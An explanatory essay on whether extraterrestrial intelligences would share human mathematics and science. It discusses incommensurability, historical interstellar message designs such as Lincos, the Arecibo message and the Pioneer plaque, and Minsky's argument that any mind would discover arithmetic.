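# Would Extraterrestrial Intelligences Share Human Science and Mathematics?

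## What would it mean for two intelligences to share a science?

Astronomers, philosophers and mathematicians have disagreed for more than three centuries about whether intelligent beings on other worlds would arrive at the same mathematics and physics as humans. These extraterrestrial intelligences, or "aliens" for short, are hypothetical non-human species able to solve hard, novel problems. The question became practical when astronomers began to listen for radio signals from other stars, because a message between strangers needs a subject, and science is the usual candidate for one that both sides would know. The question also bears on the nature of human science, which may be what any careful inquirer would end up with, or may owe a good deal to the senses and history of one species.

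The case for expecting agreement is that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, so alien science will overlap with ours. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, called this the one world, one science argument and judged it untenable. Its premise has good support. The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, notes that nineteenth-century scientists worked out the second law of thermodynamics with primitive engines and flasks of gas, and that it also holds when black holes merge more than a billion light-years away. But a law can hold everywhere without everyone discovering it. The dispute is over whether aliens would discover the same laws, which some physicists assume without hesitation. Whiteson quotes a string theorist who is sure that aliens will discover string theory.

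### Four senses of "the same science"

Part of the trouble is that "the same science" can mean at least four things.

- Two sciences share topics when they investigate the same parts of nature. A species that evolved under a crust of ice might have excellent chemistry and no astronomy.
- They share truths when there are facts that both have got right, in whatever words.
- They share concepts when they sort the world into the same categories, so that the same things count as a planet, a force or a species. Philosophers call a group's whole stock of such categories its conceptual scheme.
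- They are translatable when each side can restate in its own terms whatever the other side can state, even where it has no ready word for it.

Two theories can share a topic and still describe the world very differently, as the history of planetary astronomy shows. In the system of Ptolemy, the second-century Greek astronomer, the Earth stands still. Each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger circle, the deferent. In 1543, Copernicus put the Sun in the middle and had the Earth move round it. Both systems address the same topic, which is where a planet such as Mars will appear among the stars on a given night.

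The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems agree almost entirely about where the planets appear in the sky, and a little algebra shows why if both are simplified to uniform circular motion. Let M be the arrow from the Sun to Mars and E the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction M − E. Ptolemy gets the same arrow by adding two circular motions, a deferent that matches M and an epicycle that matches −E. Both systems therefore put Mars in the same place in the sky every night, including the weeks when it seems to move backwards, but they contradict each other about whether the Earth moves.

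Ptolemy and Copernicus also have different concepts of a planet. For Ptolemy, a planet is a light that wanders against the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon are planets and the Earth is not. Copernicus counts the Earth as a planet and excludes the Sun and the Moon, because for him a planet is a body that circles the Sun.

Translation between them is only partial. A Copernican can convert any Ptolemaic table of positions with the subtraction above, but Ptolemy can't recover Copernicus's planetary distances. The observed directions determine only the ratio between a planet's two circles (about two-thirds for Mars) and leave the overall size of each pair open. For Copernicus, the arrow −E is the Earth's own orbit and appears in every planet's pair of circles, so the separate ratios become distances on a single scale. Kepler's rule, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length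 of its year, requires that scale. The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, in *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd*, counted the rule among the main reasons for preferring Copernicus.

Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity show nearly the reverse pattern. They give almost identical planetary positions; the best-known discrepancy, in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, is 43 seconds of arc per century. Yet Shapere (1998) reports in *Incommensurability* that the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held "mass" to be a radically different concept in each tradition. If they were right, two sciences can agree about almost every observation in a field while using a central word for different things.

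Differences of notation are shallower than any of this. In an interview for The Planetary Society's *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), Whiteson says that he would want a map to see whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and he supposes that someone who thinks in algebra would want equations. He treats these as two forms of an answer. Still, a people with a clumsy notation could miss truths that its concepts would allow it to state. Whiteson's co-author, the cartoonist Andy Warner, mentions in the same interview how awkward Roman numerals make fractions.

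### Convergent realism and incommensurability

Convergent realism is the view that successful inquirers, wherever they start, tend towards the same theories because those theories track the same reality. Kuhn rejected it. An encyclopedia passage about Kuhn, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, describes it as the position that science aims at a unified, accurate and complete description of a largely human-independent world, and increasingly succeeds. If convergent realism is right, alien science and ours will come to overlap, given time. The view leaves open how long this would take and whether two unfinished sciences would overlap today.

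The opposing expectation is that the two sciences would be incommensurable, a term that comes from geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea to Euclid. The standard example is the side and diagonal of a square, which have no common measure because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962 Kuhn and Feyerabend popularised the term as a metaphor for the relation between successive scientific theories. Two theories are incommensurable when no common set of concepts can express both without loss.

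How much incommensurability rules out is disputed. Shapere gives the strong version, on which the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, allows for a weaker version with "limited comparability". The geometry favours the weaker version. A square's diagonal is visibly longer than its side, and anyone can work out by how much to as many decimal places as they like, but no single unit fits a whole number of times into both. The theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus can be compared in much the same way, at least on the position of Mars.

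A convergent realist and a believer in incommensurability could both accept that alien and human predictions might converge, since this could happen even if the concepts behind them never did. They disagree directly about concepts and translation. Much of the argument since the 1960s has been at cross purposes because one side was defending shared truths while the other was denying shared concepts.

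### From Huygens to the present

Speculation about inhabited worlds is as old as the Greek atomists, but Huygens went further than most by asking what the inhabitants would know. He finished his *Cosmotheoros* in January 1695 and died that July. According to the *Introduction* to a modern online edition, the book was published in Latin in 1698 and in English translation the same year. Huygens allowed that the "Planetarians" might differ from us in shape, passions and some of their morals, but he held that they would reason about magnitude and quantity as we do, though they might know more or less about them.

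Huygens had two arguments, one stronger than the other. The first was that Earth is only one planet among several, so it would be conceited to suppose that it alone has astronomers. Astronomers need instruments, and instruments need circles divided into equal parts, so the inhabitants of other planets must have geometry and arithmetic. They must also have writing, to hand down their observations. The weakest step is the first, that other planets have astronomers. Huygens raised the objection that on Earth only Europe (as he believed) had advanced astronomy, and only lately, and replied that such sciences are the reward of long labour. That explains why a science might come late, but it hardly shows that one must arise on Jupiter. His second argument doesn't depend on whether other planets have astronomers. He wrote that the principles of geometry are the same in all times and places, and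 hold on Jupiter and Saturn as they do here. He thought the harmonious intervals in music are also fixed everywhere, but nations on Earth sing by quite different rules, and the planets may have rules of their own.

By the early 1900s closer study had shown the neighbouring planets to be barren, and philosophers largely dropped the subject of extraterrestrials, according to the blog essay *Philosophy of extraterrestrials* (2017). Radio astronomy revived it around 1960. In 1961 the American astrophysicist Frank Drake proposed an equation to estimate how many civilisations might be able to communicate with us. The physicist Edward Purcell and the astronomer Carl Sagan both expected science to supply the common ground, but others had doubts. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who remarked in 1962 that our science has pursued certain questions at the expense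 of others and that another world may have asked its basic questions differently. Freitas also cites the Russian astronomer L. M. Gindilis, who in 1972 raised the possibility of "nonintersecting systems of knowledge". Oppenheimer's worry is mainly that the two sciences would cover different topics, while Gindilis's is that the two sides might have no knowledge in common even though they live in one physical universe.

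Edward Regis's 1985 collection, *Extraterrestrials: Science and Alien Intelligence*, included both camps. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that evolving minds would arrive at the same simple ideas, including arithmetic, while Rescher argued that alien science might differ from ours in its formulation, subject matter and concepts. In *The One World, One Science Argument*, Kukla (2008) conceded a good deal to the optimists but objected that two civilisations may each know only part of the truth, and these parts may differ.

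Whiteson and Warner took up the question for a general audience in their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025). They start with Drake's number of civilisations and multiply it by four fractions:

N(aliens) × f(science) × f(communication) × f(questions) × f(answers)

The four fractions are the shares of civilisations that practise experimental science, that we could reach mutual understanding with, that ask questions like ours, and whose answers resemble ours. Whiteson told Lee, in *Aliens Might Not Do Physics Like We Do, and That's a Problem*, that because the fractions are multiplied, the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Even if each fraction were one half, only one civilisation in sixteen would meet all four conditions.

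Three of the fractions correspond roughly to shared topics (questions), shared truths (answers) and translation (communication). Concepts have no fraction of their own, although different concepts would presumably lower both communication and answers. The match is less clear for the last fraction, answers. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston, 2025) describes it as whether human science would benefit from the aliens' answers, which is different from whether those answers match ours. We would learn little from an answer identical to ours but might learn a great deal from a very unfamiliar one.

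All four senses assume that aliens have a science to compare with ours, and the science fraction concerns whether they do. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, observe that smiths forged excellent swords, and people in many places separately learned to ferment bread and beer, long before anyone understood the metal or the microbes. They grant that technology develops faster with such understanding. These crafts are weak evidence that anyone could cross interstellar space by trial and error.

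### Evidence without aliens

Nobody can measure any of these fractions. Instead, researchers have a set of stand-ins, each of which resembles an alien in some respects but not in others.

Formal results have the widest reach, because a proof holds on any planet for anything that meets its assumptions. Aliens might not meet them, however. Whiteson imagines beings made of plasma in a star's atmosphere, with no sharp edges between their bodies, who might have the continuous number line without ever having singled out the whole numbers. Theorems about whole numbers would still be true for these beings, but they might never have a reason to prove one.

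Animals can sense the same surroundings in very different ways. Some fish sense electric fields, and bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. Such differences bear on which topics a species would find obvious and which concepts it would form first, but we can infer little from them about its theories, since no animal besides humans is known to have any. Whiteson thinks our failure to converse with whales or dolphins shows how much we have to learn about talking to other species. That may be true, but whale song may contain no statements to translate, in which case our failure to find any would be a poor guide to an exchange between scientists.

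Human cultures are the best available test of shared truths because they have produced sciences. Whiteson and Warner cite the school that Madhava of Sangamagrama founded in medieval Kerala, in southern India, which developed infinite series and parts of calculus centuries before Newton and Leibniz. This looks like two cultures reaching the same results independently, but Whiteson and Warner also stress how much the traditions borrowed from one another. Newton drew on observations by sailors who had gone as far as the Bay of Bengal, and Darwin drew on Chinese essays about breeding pigs and goldfish. The Maya come closer to an independent case because they developed astronomy and mathematics without contact with Europe or Asia, but Spanish conquerors burned many of their books. People in every culture also have the same kind of brain, so a result that two cultures share might be due to the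 brain as easily as to the world.

Undeciphered scripts are a test case for translation when there is no speaker left to ask. *Philosophy of extraterrestrials* takes as a warning how hard Egyptian hieroglyphs were to decipher, even though humans wrote them. Scholars managed it only with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek. Johnston raises the possibility that physics could serve the same purpose as the Greek text. The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the sender of an interstellar message would presumably be trying to make itself clear to strangers, which Egyptian scribes were not.

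Learning machines are the newest stand-in for alien intelligences. Some programs form variables or categories from raw data, without a human body or childhood, and experimenters can rerun them from many different starting points, which nobody can do with the history of physics. But people design these programs, choose the data and set the task, and much of the data is human writing. When a program arrives at a familiar concept, researchers first need to check whether people had already built that concept into the design, data or task.

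## Why were messages to aliens written in mathematics, and would they be understood?

People who share no language usually begin by pointing. In an old story about a voyage to the Moon, which the London Review of Books (2020) retells, a traveller named Gonsales points at a swan or a star and notes which tune the inhabitants whistle. But any planet that might be habitable is at least four light years away, too far for anyone there to see us pointing. Whiteson and the physicist Sean Carroll discussed this problem on Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*. Two parties standing in front of a doughnut can agree on a word for it, but without a shared setting the prospects for communication looked "almost hopeless".

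Numbers partly escape the problem because a radio signal can contain an example of a number, such as three pulses, but not an example of a swan. In 1952 the British mathematician Lancelot Hogben proposed a scheme based on this. The cryptologist Lambros Callimahos said in a 1965 talk, *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that Hogben considered number the most universal concept for the purpose. Hogben's scheme would have sent whole numbers as pulses, with a distinctive signal for each of plus, minus and equals. Callimahos called the general task "inverse cryptography" because the sender wants the meaning to be as easy as possible to find.

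### Teaching a language by example

The basic technique is to repeat an unknown sign among known ones until only one sensible meaning fits. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, the communications engineer Brian McConnell (2021) gives an example for a reader who already knows the numerals and the equals sign. The first four of its eight lines are 1 ? 1 = 2, 1 ? 2 = 3, 2 ? 1 = 3 and 2 ? 2 = 4.

The examples work by ruling out wrong interpretations. A reader who guesses that "?" means "multiply the two numbers and add one" will get the right result in the first three lines but not in the fourth, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. But no finite list can rule out every alternative. Addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3, fits all eight of McConnell's lines because none of their results is greater than 4. The sender is relying on the reader to try ordinary addition first.

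Callimahos took the technique further in a message written as if aliens had sent it to us. It has 30 short transmissions and uses 32 different radio signals, which he prints as letters and other characters. The letters A to J stand for the numbers 1 to 10. A few of the lines show how the rest follows.

| Signals | In our notation | What the reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| A K A L B | 1 + 1 = 2 | K is plus and L is equals |
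| F M F L N | 6 − 6 = 0 | N is zero, once earlier lines have taught M as minus |
| J L AN | ten = 10 | Numerals have places, in base ten |
| B K C L [new code]; B K C L E | 2 + 3 = ?; 2 + 3 = 5 | The code marks a question |
| B K D L E; [new code] | 2 + 4 = 5; false | The code marks a false statement |

Later lines define π by the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which adds up to a quarter of π, and give its value as roughly 3.14159. Transmission 21 uses only signs already introduced to state that e^(π√−1) + 1 = 0. Callimahos intended it as a boast about how much more the senders could teach. By the end, he can join the codes for "true" and "question" to ask the aliens whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture claims. The reader still has to guess what the senders intend. For example, the code after "2 + 4 = 5" could equally mean "false", "mistake"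 or "don't write this".

The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already extended the idea from arithmetic to human conduct in *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse* (1960). He starts by representing numbers as pulses, then places a new signal between two groups of pulses. He repeats this with other pairs, always putting the larger group on the same side, until the signal obviously means "greater than". He teaches "equals" and "plus" in the same way, then replaces the long strings of pulses with binary numerals.

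Freudenthal next introduces letters that stand for any number, along with the signs of logic. "If x is greater than 5, then x is greater than 3" is true for every x, so a series of these statements can teach "if … then". To teach time, he again includes a sample of what he is naming, by sending a signal and then the number of seconds it lasted.

A radio signal can't contain a sample of behaviour, so Freudenthal wrote conversations between characters. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *Showing Off to the Universe*, compares this part of Lincos to small scenes from a stage play, written in the notation of mathematical logic. In one scene, a character asks another for the x that makes 4x equal to 10. The other answers 10/4, and the first replies with a sign that Freudenthal means as "bad". Only the answer 5/2 gets the sign for "good". Since 10/4 and 5/2 are equal, an attentive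 reader could work out that "bad" doesn't mean "false". Working out what it does mean would be much harder, because the scene depends on the human classroom rule that fractions should be in their lowest terms.

Callimahos reported that those who had studied the book generally agreed Lincos was too difficult. Wolfram blames the notation, which follows Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and makes even simple ideas look complicated. Minsky defended Lincos because he expected any intelligence to find the same arithmetic simple.

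More recent designers have suggested sending computer programs. McConnell argues that a programming language needs only a few signs, for arithmetic, comparison, branching, memory and the definition of functions, and that a sender can teach each of them with examples. Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, built such a language, CosmicOS, from four symbols: 0, 1 and a pair of brackets. A reader can run a program and see what happens, which nobody can do with a scene from Lincos. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant bodies in a planetary system would take less than 100 kilobytes. A receiver with good telescopes might check some of its output against the sender's own planets.

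### Pictures and prime numbers

Callimahos thought it safe to assume that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent. A sender who agrees can skip most of the lessons and transmit a picture. After attending a 1961 conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, Bernard Oliver composed a message of 1,271 binary digits, or bits, to show how this could work. Since 1,271 is the product of the primes 31 and 41, the bits fill a rectangle in only two ways, as 31 lines of 41 or as 41 lines of 31. One more bit would allow fourteen ways. The ones and zeros form recognisable shapes in lines of 41 but look more like noise in lines of 31.

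Oliver, like Callimahos, wrote his message as if aliens had sent it. In Callimahos's reading, a sun is at the upper left, with eight numbered planets in a column below it. Diagrams of hydrogen, carbon and oxygen atoms are at the top. One of two upright figures points to the fourth planet, presumably their home, while the other points to the number six. Callimahos takes the six to mean that the beings have six fingers on each hand and so probably count in base 12. A bracket beside the second figure encloses the number 11. If the unit is the 21-centimetre wavelength of the transmission, the beings are 2.31 metres tall.

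Some of these inferences are much safer than others. The planets come with numbers that confirm their order, but there is no similar check on the inference about fingers. Callimahos concludes from the wavy line and fish at the third planet that the beings have visited Earth and must have space travel, though a robot probe would explain the fish equally well.

Drake used a similar grid for the message that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted in 1974. It has 1,679 bits, which is 23 × 73. In lines of 23, it shows the numbers from one to ten, the atomic numbers of five elements, the components of DNA, a human figure, the Solar System and the telescope. To read either message, a receiver must already be able to do the following:

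1. **Count the bits.** This means catching all of them, and McConnell thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would detect a transmission at its start and read it through in one pass. A receiver that missed a single bit of the Arecibo message would have 1,678, which is 2 × 839 and makes no picture.
2. **Factor the total.** A patient receiver could do without this step by trying every line length in turn. Lines of 23 would produce the most regular pattern even with a bit missing at the end.
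3. **Lay the bits out in a plane.** Nothing in the signal indicates which side is the left, so the picture may come out as a mirror image, though this would do little harm.
4. **Read shapes as pictures.** The receiver has to see a patch of dots as the outline of a body, and to accept that a person, a planet and a molecule can appear side by side at completely different scales.

The first three tasks need only elementary mathematics and some persistence. The last depends on human drawing habits, and factoring would not help a receiver who lacked them. The numbers in the picture also depend on context. A receiver would recognize 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15 as hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus only if it thought of numbering the elements by their protons.

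### From the Pioneer plaque to the Cosmic Call

Message designers favoured images almost as much as mathematics, according to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part V*, and most messages combine the two. The plaque on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, is addressed to what The Planetary Society's *Pioneer Plaque* calls "scientifically educated inhabitants" of another star system. A symbol at the top left shows a hydrogen atom in two states. The change between them produces radiation with a wavelength of 21 centimetres and a period of about 0.7 billionths of a second, which serve as the plaque's units of length and time.

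Further down, lines run from the Sun to 14 pulsars, stars whose radio pulses arrive at very regular intervals. A binary number beside each line gives the pulsar's period in hydrogen units. A finder could use this map to work out where the plaque came from. Because pulsars slow down over time, the finder could also compare the engraved periods with the current ones to work out when it left Earth. The Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Plaque* notes the presumption that a civilisation with radio astronomy would be able to understand pulsars.

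The plaque assumes little mathematics, since the finder needs only to recognise binary numerals and multiply them by a unit. It assumes far more about drawing conventions. Sagan and his co-authors wrote that the hydrogen symbol "should be readily recognizable to the physicists of other civilizations". Wolfram could work it out because he is a human physicist, but he objects that the little arrows for the spins of the proton and electron are an arbitrary convention of human textbooks. He asks why the designers didn't just draw a line 21.1 centimetres long. Such a line would have fitted on the plaque, which is 22.9 centimetres wide.

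The designers did notice and remove some conventions. New Humanist's *Sexism in space* reports that the artist Linda Salzman Sagan first drew the man and woman holding hands, then realised that an extraterrestrial might take them for a single creature. The man's raised hand stayed, although a finder has no way of knowing that it is a greeting. An arrow shows the spacecraft's direction, but Wolfram wonders whether all aliens go through a stage of shooting arrowheads.

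The records on the two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, also rely on the hydrogen atom. Jalopnik's *Here's What's On The Golden Record* explains that the cover uses it to define the unit of time for the playing instructions. One turn of the record takes 3.6 seconds, or about five billion units. The record also carries 116 images as scan lines, and the first is a plain circle. A finder who gets the proportions wrong will see an oval and can correct the mistake if they expect a circle.

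A finder of Voyager's Golden Record again needs no mathematics beyond binary numerals and a unit. But the record also relies on the conventions of the record player and of human eyes and ears. Discover Magazine's *Will Aliens Understand Voyager's Golden Record?* starts from the large assumption that finders have eyes or ears similar to ours. Wolfram points out that phonograph records seemed universally obvious in 1977, and that the natural way to read one now would be to photograph the whole disc.

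The Cosmic Call, designed by the Canadian physicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, is closer to Lincos. A radio telescope in Crimea sent it to nearby stars in 1999, and a revised version followed in 2003. The 1999 version has 23 pages, each a grid of 127 by 127 bits. Since 127 is prime, a page has only one possible layout. The pages start with numerals and arithmetic and move through algebra, geometry, chemistry and physics to human biology, with an invented symbol for each new idea.

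The message moves from arithmetic to physics on its eighth page. The blog series *A message to the aliens* (2015) explains that this page has a diagram of hydrogen's energy levels, with a wavelength and a frequency for each jump between levels. One pair is 656.2852 nanometres and 456.8021 terahertz. Multiplying the two values in any pair gives about 299,792,458 metres per second, the speed of light. A reader who knows the colours of hydrogen can therefore identify the glyphs for wavelength, frequency, metre and hertz together, and the constant product confirms the guess.

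Other pages allow similar checks. A reader who doesn't recognise the gravitational constant G can calculate it from the Earth's mass M, its radius R and the acceleration g at its surface, because G = gR²/M. The message was written for readers who know algebra and have a physics that includes these quantities. Its main convention is that each glyph keeps the same meaning on every page, but it also uses pictures, including the man and woman from the Pioneer plaque.

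In 2022 Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues proposed a successor, *A Beacon in the Galaxy*. It also starts with basic mathematics and physics, then moves to the chemistry of life, pictures of the human body and an invitation to reply. It locates the Sun using globular clusters, the dense balls of old stars around the Milky Way, instead of pulsars. Like the Cosmic Call, it assumes that arithmetic can introduce the symbols for everything else and that the reader will see grids of bits as drawings and maps.

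### Human readers

Designers can test their messages on people, and the results are discouraging. Hackaday's *If Aliens Came By, Would We Even Notice?* (2021) notes that the Arecibo message resembled an earlier test message that few people could decode. Carroll, who has seen the contents of the Voyager record, doubted that he could decode them, "and I'm a fellow human being". Whiteson credited Sagan and Drake with "a lot of wonderful optimism".

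A blogger made a much more thorough attempt in *A message to the aliens*, going through the Cosmic Call page by page. He thought the physics pages were mostly good, and admired a drawing of the Earth's terrain in which a falling object traces a parabola, so that the reader can tell which way is down. But he also found plain errors. The table of elements includes an impossible uranium-208, and he couldn't tell whether the number or the element was wrong. The message also shows sound as a wave that moves up and down, but real sound waves compress the air along their direction of travel.

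Some of the difficulties were in the language itself. The message uses one notation for chemical compounds on page 14 and another on page 18. The blogger was "still in the dark" about one glyph after seeing every page on which it occurs. The last page matters more than most because it puts questions to the aliens, and the senders presumably want an answer, but he called it "irritating in its vagueness and confusion".

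When people try to decode a message, their failures are stronger evidence than their successes. A human reader shares the senders' eyesight, schooling and textbooks, so a message that baffles one is likely to baffle an alien as well. A reader who succeeds may have relied on the mathematics or on that shared background. But nobody expects a lone reader to decode a message in an evening. McConnell thinks that if a message reached us, anyone with an internet connection and a hypothesis could help decode it, and an alien civilisation might have similar numbers working on ours.

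### Does mathematics show that anyone is there?

Wolfram objects more generally that mathematics wouldn't distinguish us from the rest of nature. As a consultant on the film *Arrival*, he tried to convey mathematics without any assumptions and found that he had to start from simpler rules, such as those of cellular automata. A basic cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a rule that determines the colour of each cell in the next row from the cells just above it. Very short rules can produce elaborate patterns, and so can many physical systems. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that all such systems beyond a very basic level, including brains and the weather, perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, an elaborate pattern doesn't prove that intelligence produced it.

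Simple patterns don't prove intelligence either. Wind can make hexagons in sand, and clouds form an enormous one around Saturn's north pole, although Kant thought that a regular hexagon in the sand could only have a rational cause. An advanced civilisation might move stars into an equilateral triangle to announce itself, but the Trojan asteroids naturally form one with Jupiter and the Sun. In 1899 the inventor Nikola Tesla picked up radio signals a little like Morse code and concluded that they came from Mars, but they came from the Earth's ionosphere and magnetosphere.

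The usual reply is to send prime numbers. The aliens in Sagan's novel *Contact* begin with the first hundred primes, a pattern that no known natural phenomenon produces, according to Centauri Dreams' *Civilizations Beyond Earth* (2013). Bruce Betts, chief scientist of The Planetary Society, thinks a string of primes from space would have to come from someone intelligent, "or at least we sure as heck don't know" of another source. His qualification matters because Tesla didn't know of a natural source for his signals either. But Tesla's signals were only rhythmic, and a hundred primes in order are much less likely to occur by chance. Individual primes do appear in nature (some cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17), but nobody has found a lifeless process that produces the primes in order.

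So the primes probably work as a way to get attention. Wolfram's objection also matters little for the arithmetic in Lincos, which only has to teach a vocabulary. His further argument is harder to answer. He says the only real information in a mathematical message is the sender's choice of what to show, and the reader needs some shared culture to interpret that choice. In his example, a set of cellular automata all double the length of their input. Humans can see the doubling as the point of the set, but readers with a different intellectual history might have no way to talk about it. For hundreds of years, art books reproduced nested patterns from the 1200s, and nobody remarked on the nesting until fractals became a subject. Lincos teaches each sign through what a row of examples has in common, so it could fail with readers who know all the arithmetic but notice a different regularity.

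## Would any intelligence arrive at our arithmetic?

A message such as Lincos works only if the sender and reader find the same ideas simple. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that this almost certainly holds for arithmetic, because any mind that searches through simple processes will find counting early and find nothing else quite like it. He called his arguments "very weak" and asked readers to pretend, for brevity, that things were clearer than they are.

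Minsky argues that speed distinguishes intelligence. Birds don't qualify just because they fly, since flight took something like a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people worked it out in hundreds of person-years. The animals that build coral reefs don't qualify either, though they build on a larger scale than the Egyptians did.

### Objects, causes and goals

Minsky began with what he called economics, the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argued that every intelligence must therefore develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and some way to remember the procedures that worked. The idea of a thing helps it manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps it manage time.

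In the essay, Minsky imagines a critic asking why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes at once instead of dividing them into things. He replies that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) subsets of features, so a creature that stored scenes whole would never see the same one twice and could never learn from experience. To learn, it has to pick out parts that stay the same while the rest changes. Causes are useful for a similar reason, because finding an event's cause means finding the feature that best predicts which actions will bring it about.

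This is a good argument against perceiving everything at once, but it doesn't show that aliens would divide a scene into countable objects. Whiteson's plasma beings might do well by tracking temperatures and currents, which are predictable but have no edges. Minsky's evidence from language is weaker still. He thinks we say "it soon will start to rain" because our brains insist on finding something responsible for every change. But Spanish speakers say only *llueve*, "rains", so the "it" may be just a habit of English grammar.

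He also expects aliens to solve problems by replacing each difficulty with smaller ones, as in the General Problem Solver, a 1950s theory by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He admits that he can't prove they must, but he sees no other idea of comparable power.

### A search through small machines

Minsky's second argument, the sparseness principle, makes the first more precise. He claimed that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two tend to be identical. His main evidence was a search through the simplest possible computers, Turing machines.

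Alan Turing described these machines in 1936. As Wolfram explains in *Turing Machines*, each has a line of cells, called the tape, and a single active cell, called the head, which can be in one of several states. At each step, the machine's rule uses only the head's state and the colour of the cell beneath it to determine what the head writes in that cell, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The following machine has two states, A and B, and each cell is either blank or marked with a stroke.

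| State | Cell | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | leaves the stroke, moves right, stays in A |
| A | blank | writes a stroke, moves left, changes to B |
| B | stroke | leaves the stroke, moves left, stays in B |
| B | blank | leaves the blank, moves right, changes to A |

Suppose the tape has two strokes and the head starts on the left one in state A. The head moves right past both strokes, writes a third in the first blank cell, returns to the left end and starts again. Each round trip adds one stroke to the row, so the machine counts for ever.

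Each of the four lines in the table could have been any of eight instructions (two things to write, two directions and two next states). That makes 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible machines of this size, few enough to examine them all. Minsky did this with his student Daniel Bobrow, around 1961 according to Wolfram, in *History [of Turing machines]*. They also wanted to know whether any machine this small could be universal, meaning able to imitate every other Turing machine. Minsky announced in a 1962 footnote, mentioned by Brady in *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life*, that they had found none can.

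In the essay, Minsky recalls that some of the first few thousand machines stopped, many just erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. He called these A-machines and thought of them as the seeds of arithmetic. Other ways of counting, which he called B-machines, would be so much more complicated that a brain would be unlikely to find one before it had found many A-machines.

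His explanation is that small sets of rules are too few to produce most possible patterns. Two colours can fill a row of 100 cells in about 10³⁰ ways, but after any given number of steps, 4,096 machines that start from a blank tape can have produced at most 4,096 of those rows. If someone changes a few cells in one of these rows, probably no machine of that size would produce the altered version. So the simplest processes should have few near neighbours.

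### Arithmetic without the number 4

Minsky invites the reader to try to make a number system like the ordinary one but without 4. Counting goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on. The first problem is 2 + 2, because counting two steps on from 2 leads to 3 and then 5. So 2 + 2 = 5, and 5 has to be an even number. The next even numbers, two steps apart, are 7 and 9.

A person who counts four sheep in this system says "one, two, three, five", so 5 + 5 means four steps on from 5, which is 9. The new 6 is prime because it can't be split into equal groups of more than one. The new 5 behaves exactly like the old 4, the new 6 like the old 5, and the new 9 like the old 8. Removing 4 has only changed the names of the numbers from four onward. If 5 + 5 were still 10, then 9 and 10 would be the same number, and subtracting 9 from each would give 0 = 1.

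Minsky's other experiment is to make two numbers the same, such as 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from each side gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5, which used to be 9, is now 3, less than either of the numbers added. This is the arithmetic of a clock with six hours. Minsky grants that such systems have uses in abstract mathematics but calls them useless for keeping track of real things.

But the step to 0 = 6 depends on subtraction. In a system that only adds and multiplies, the numbers up to 138 can stay as they are, followed by a loop that runs from 139 to 144 and back to 139. Such a system is consistent and very similar to ordinary arithmetic, and 4 + 5 is still 9. But someone has to choose 139 and 145 and build them into the rules, which supports Minsky's claim that anything merely similar to arithmetic will be complicated and arbitrary.

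### Similar for what purpose?

Clock arithmetic is a more serious exception because it is simple. It is also useful, for example in working out what day of the week it will be in ten days. Minsky could say that it isn't really similar to arithmetic, since it can't be used to keep a tally. But whether two systems are similar depends on what one wants to do with them, and Minsky himself gives this as the reason he can't state the principle precisely.

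His own childhood provides another example. When he learned that minus times minus is plus, he wondered whether numbers could have three signs instead of two. He spent days trying multiplication tables, but none worked, and he later concluded that no such arithmetic exists. However, one system comes close. It represents the three signs as arrows of equal length, drawn from one point 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, as +1 and −1 do. Multiplying two signs means adding their angles, measured from the first arrow, and the result is always one of the three. The usual rules of algebra all hold because these are the complex numbers in an unusual notation. The drawback is that one unit of the first sign plus one of the second points between the two, so a number may need two signs at once. That would not satisfy a boy who wanted one sign per number, but it might suit a navigator,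 who works with directions.

The results of the machine search also depend on what the searcher looks for. In Wolfram's *Distribution of behavior [in Turing machines]*, each of the 4,096 machines starts on a blank tape, and all but 12 eventually repeat with a period of at most nine steps. The machine in the table above must be one of the 12, since its round trips keep getting longer. This fits Minsky's account well.

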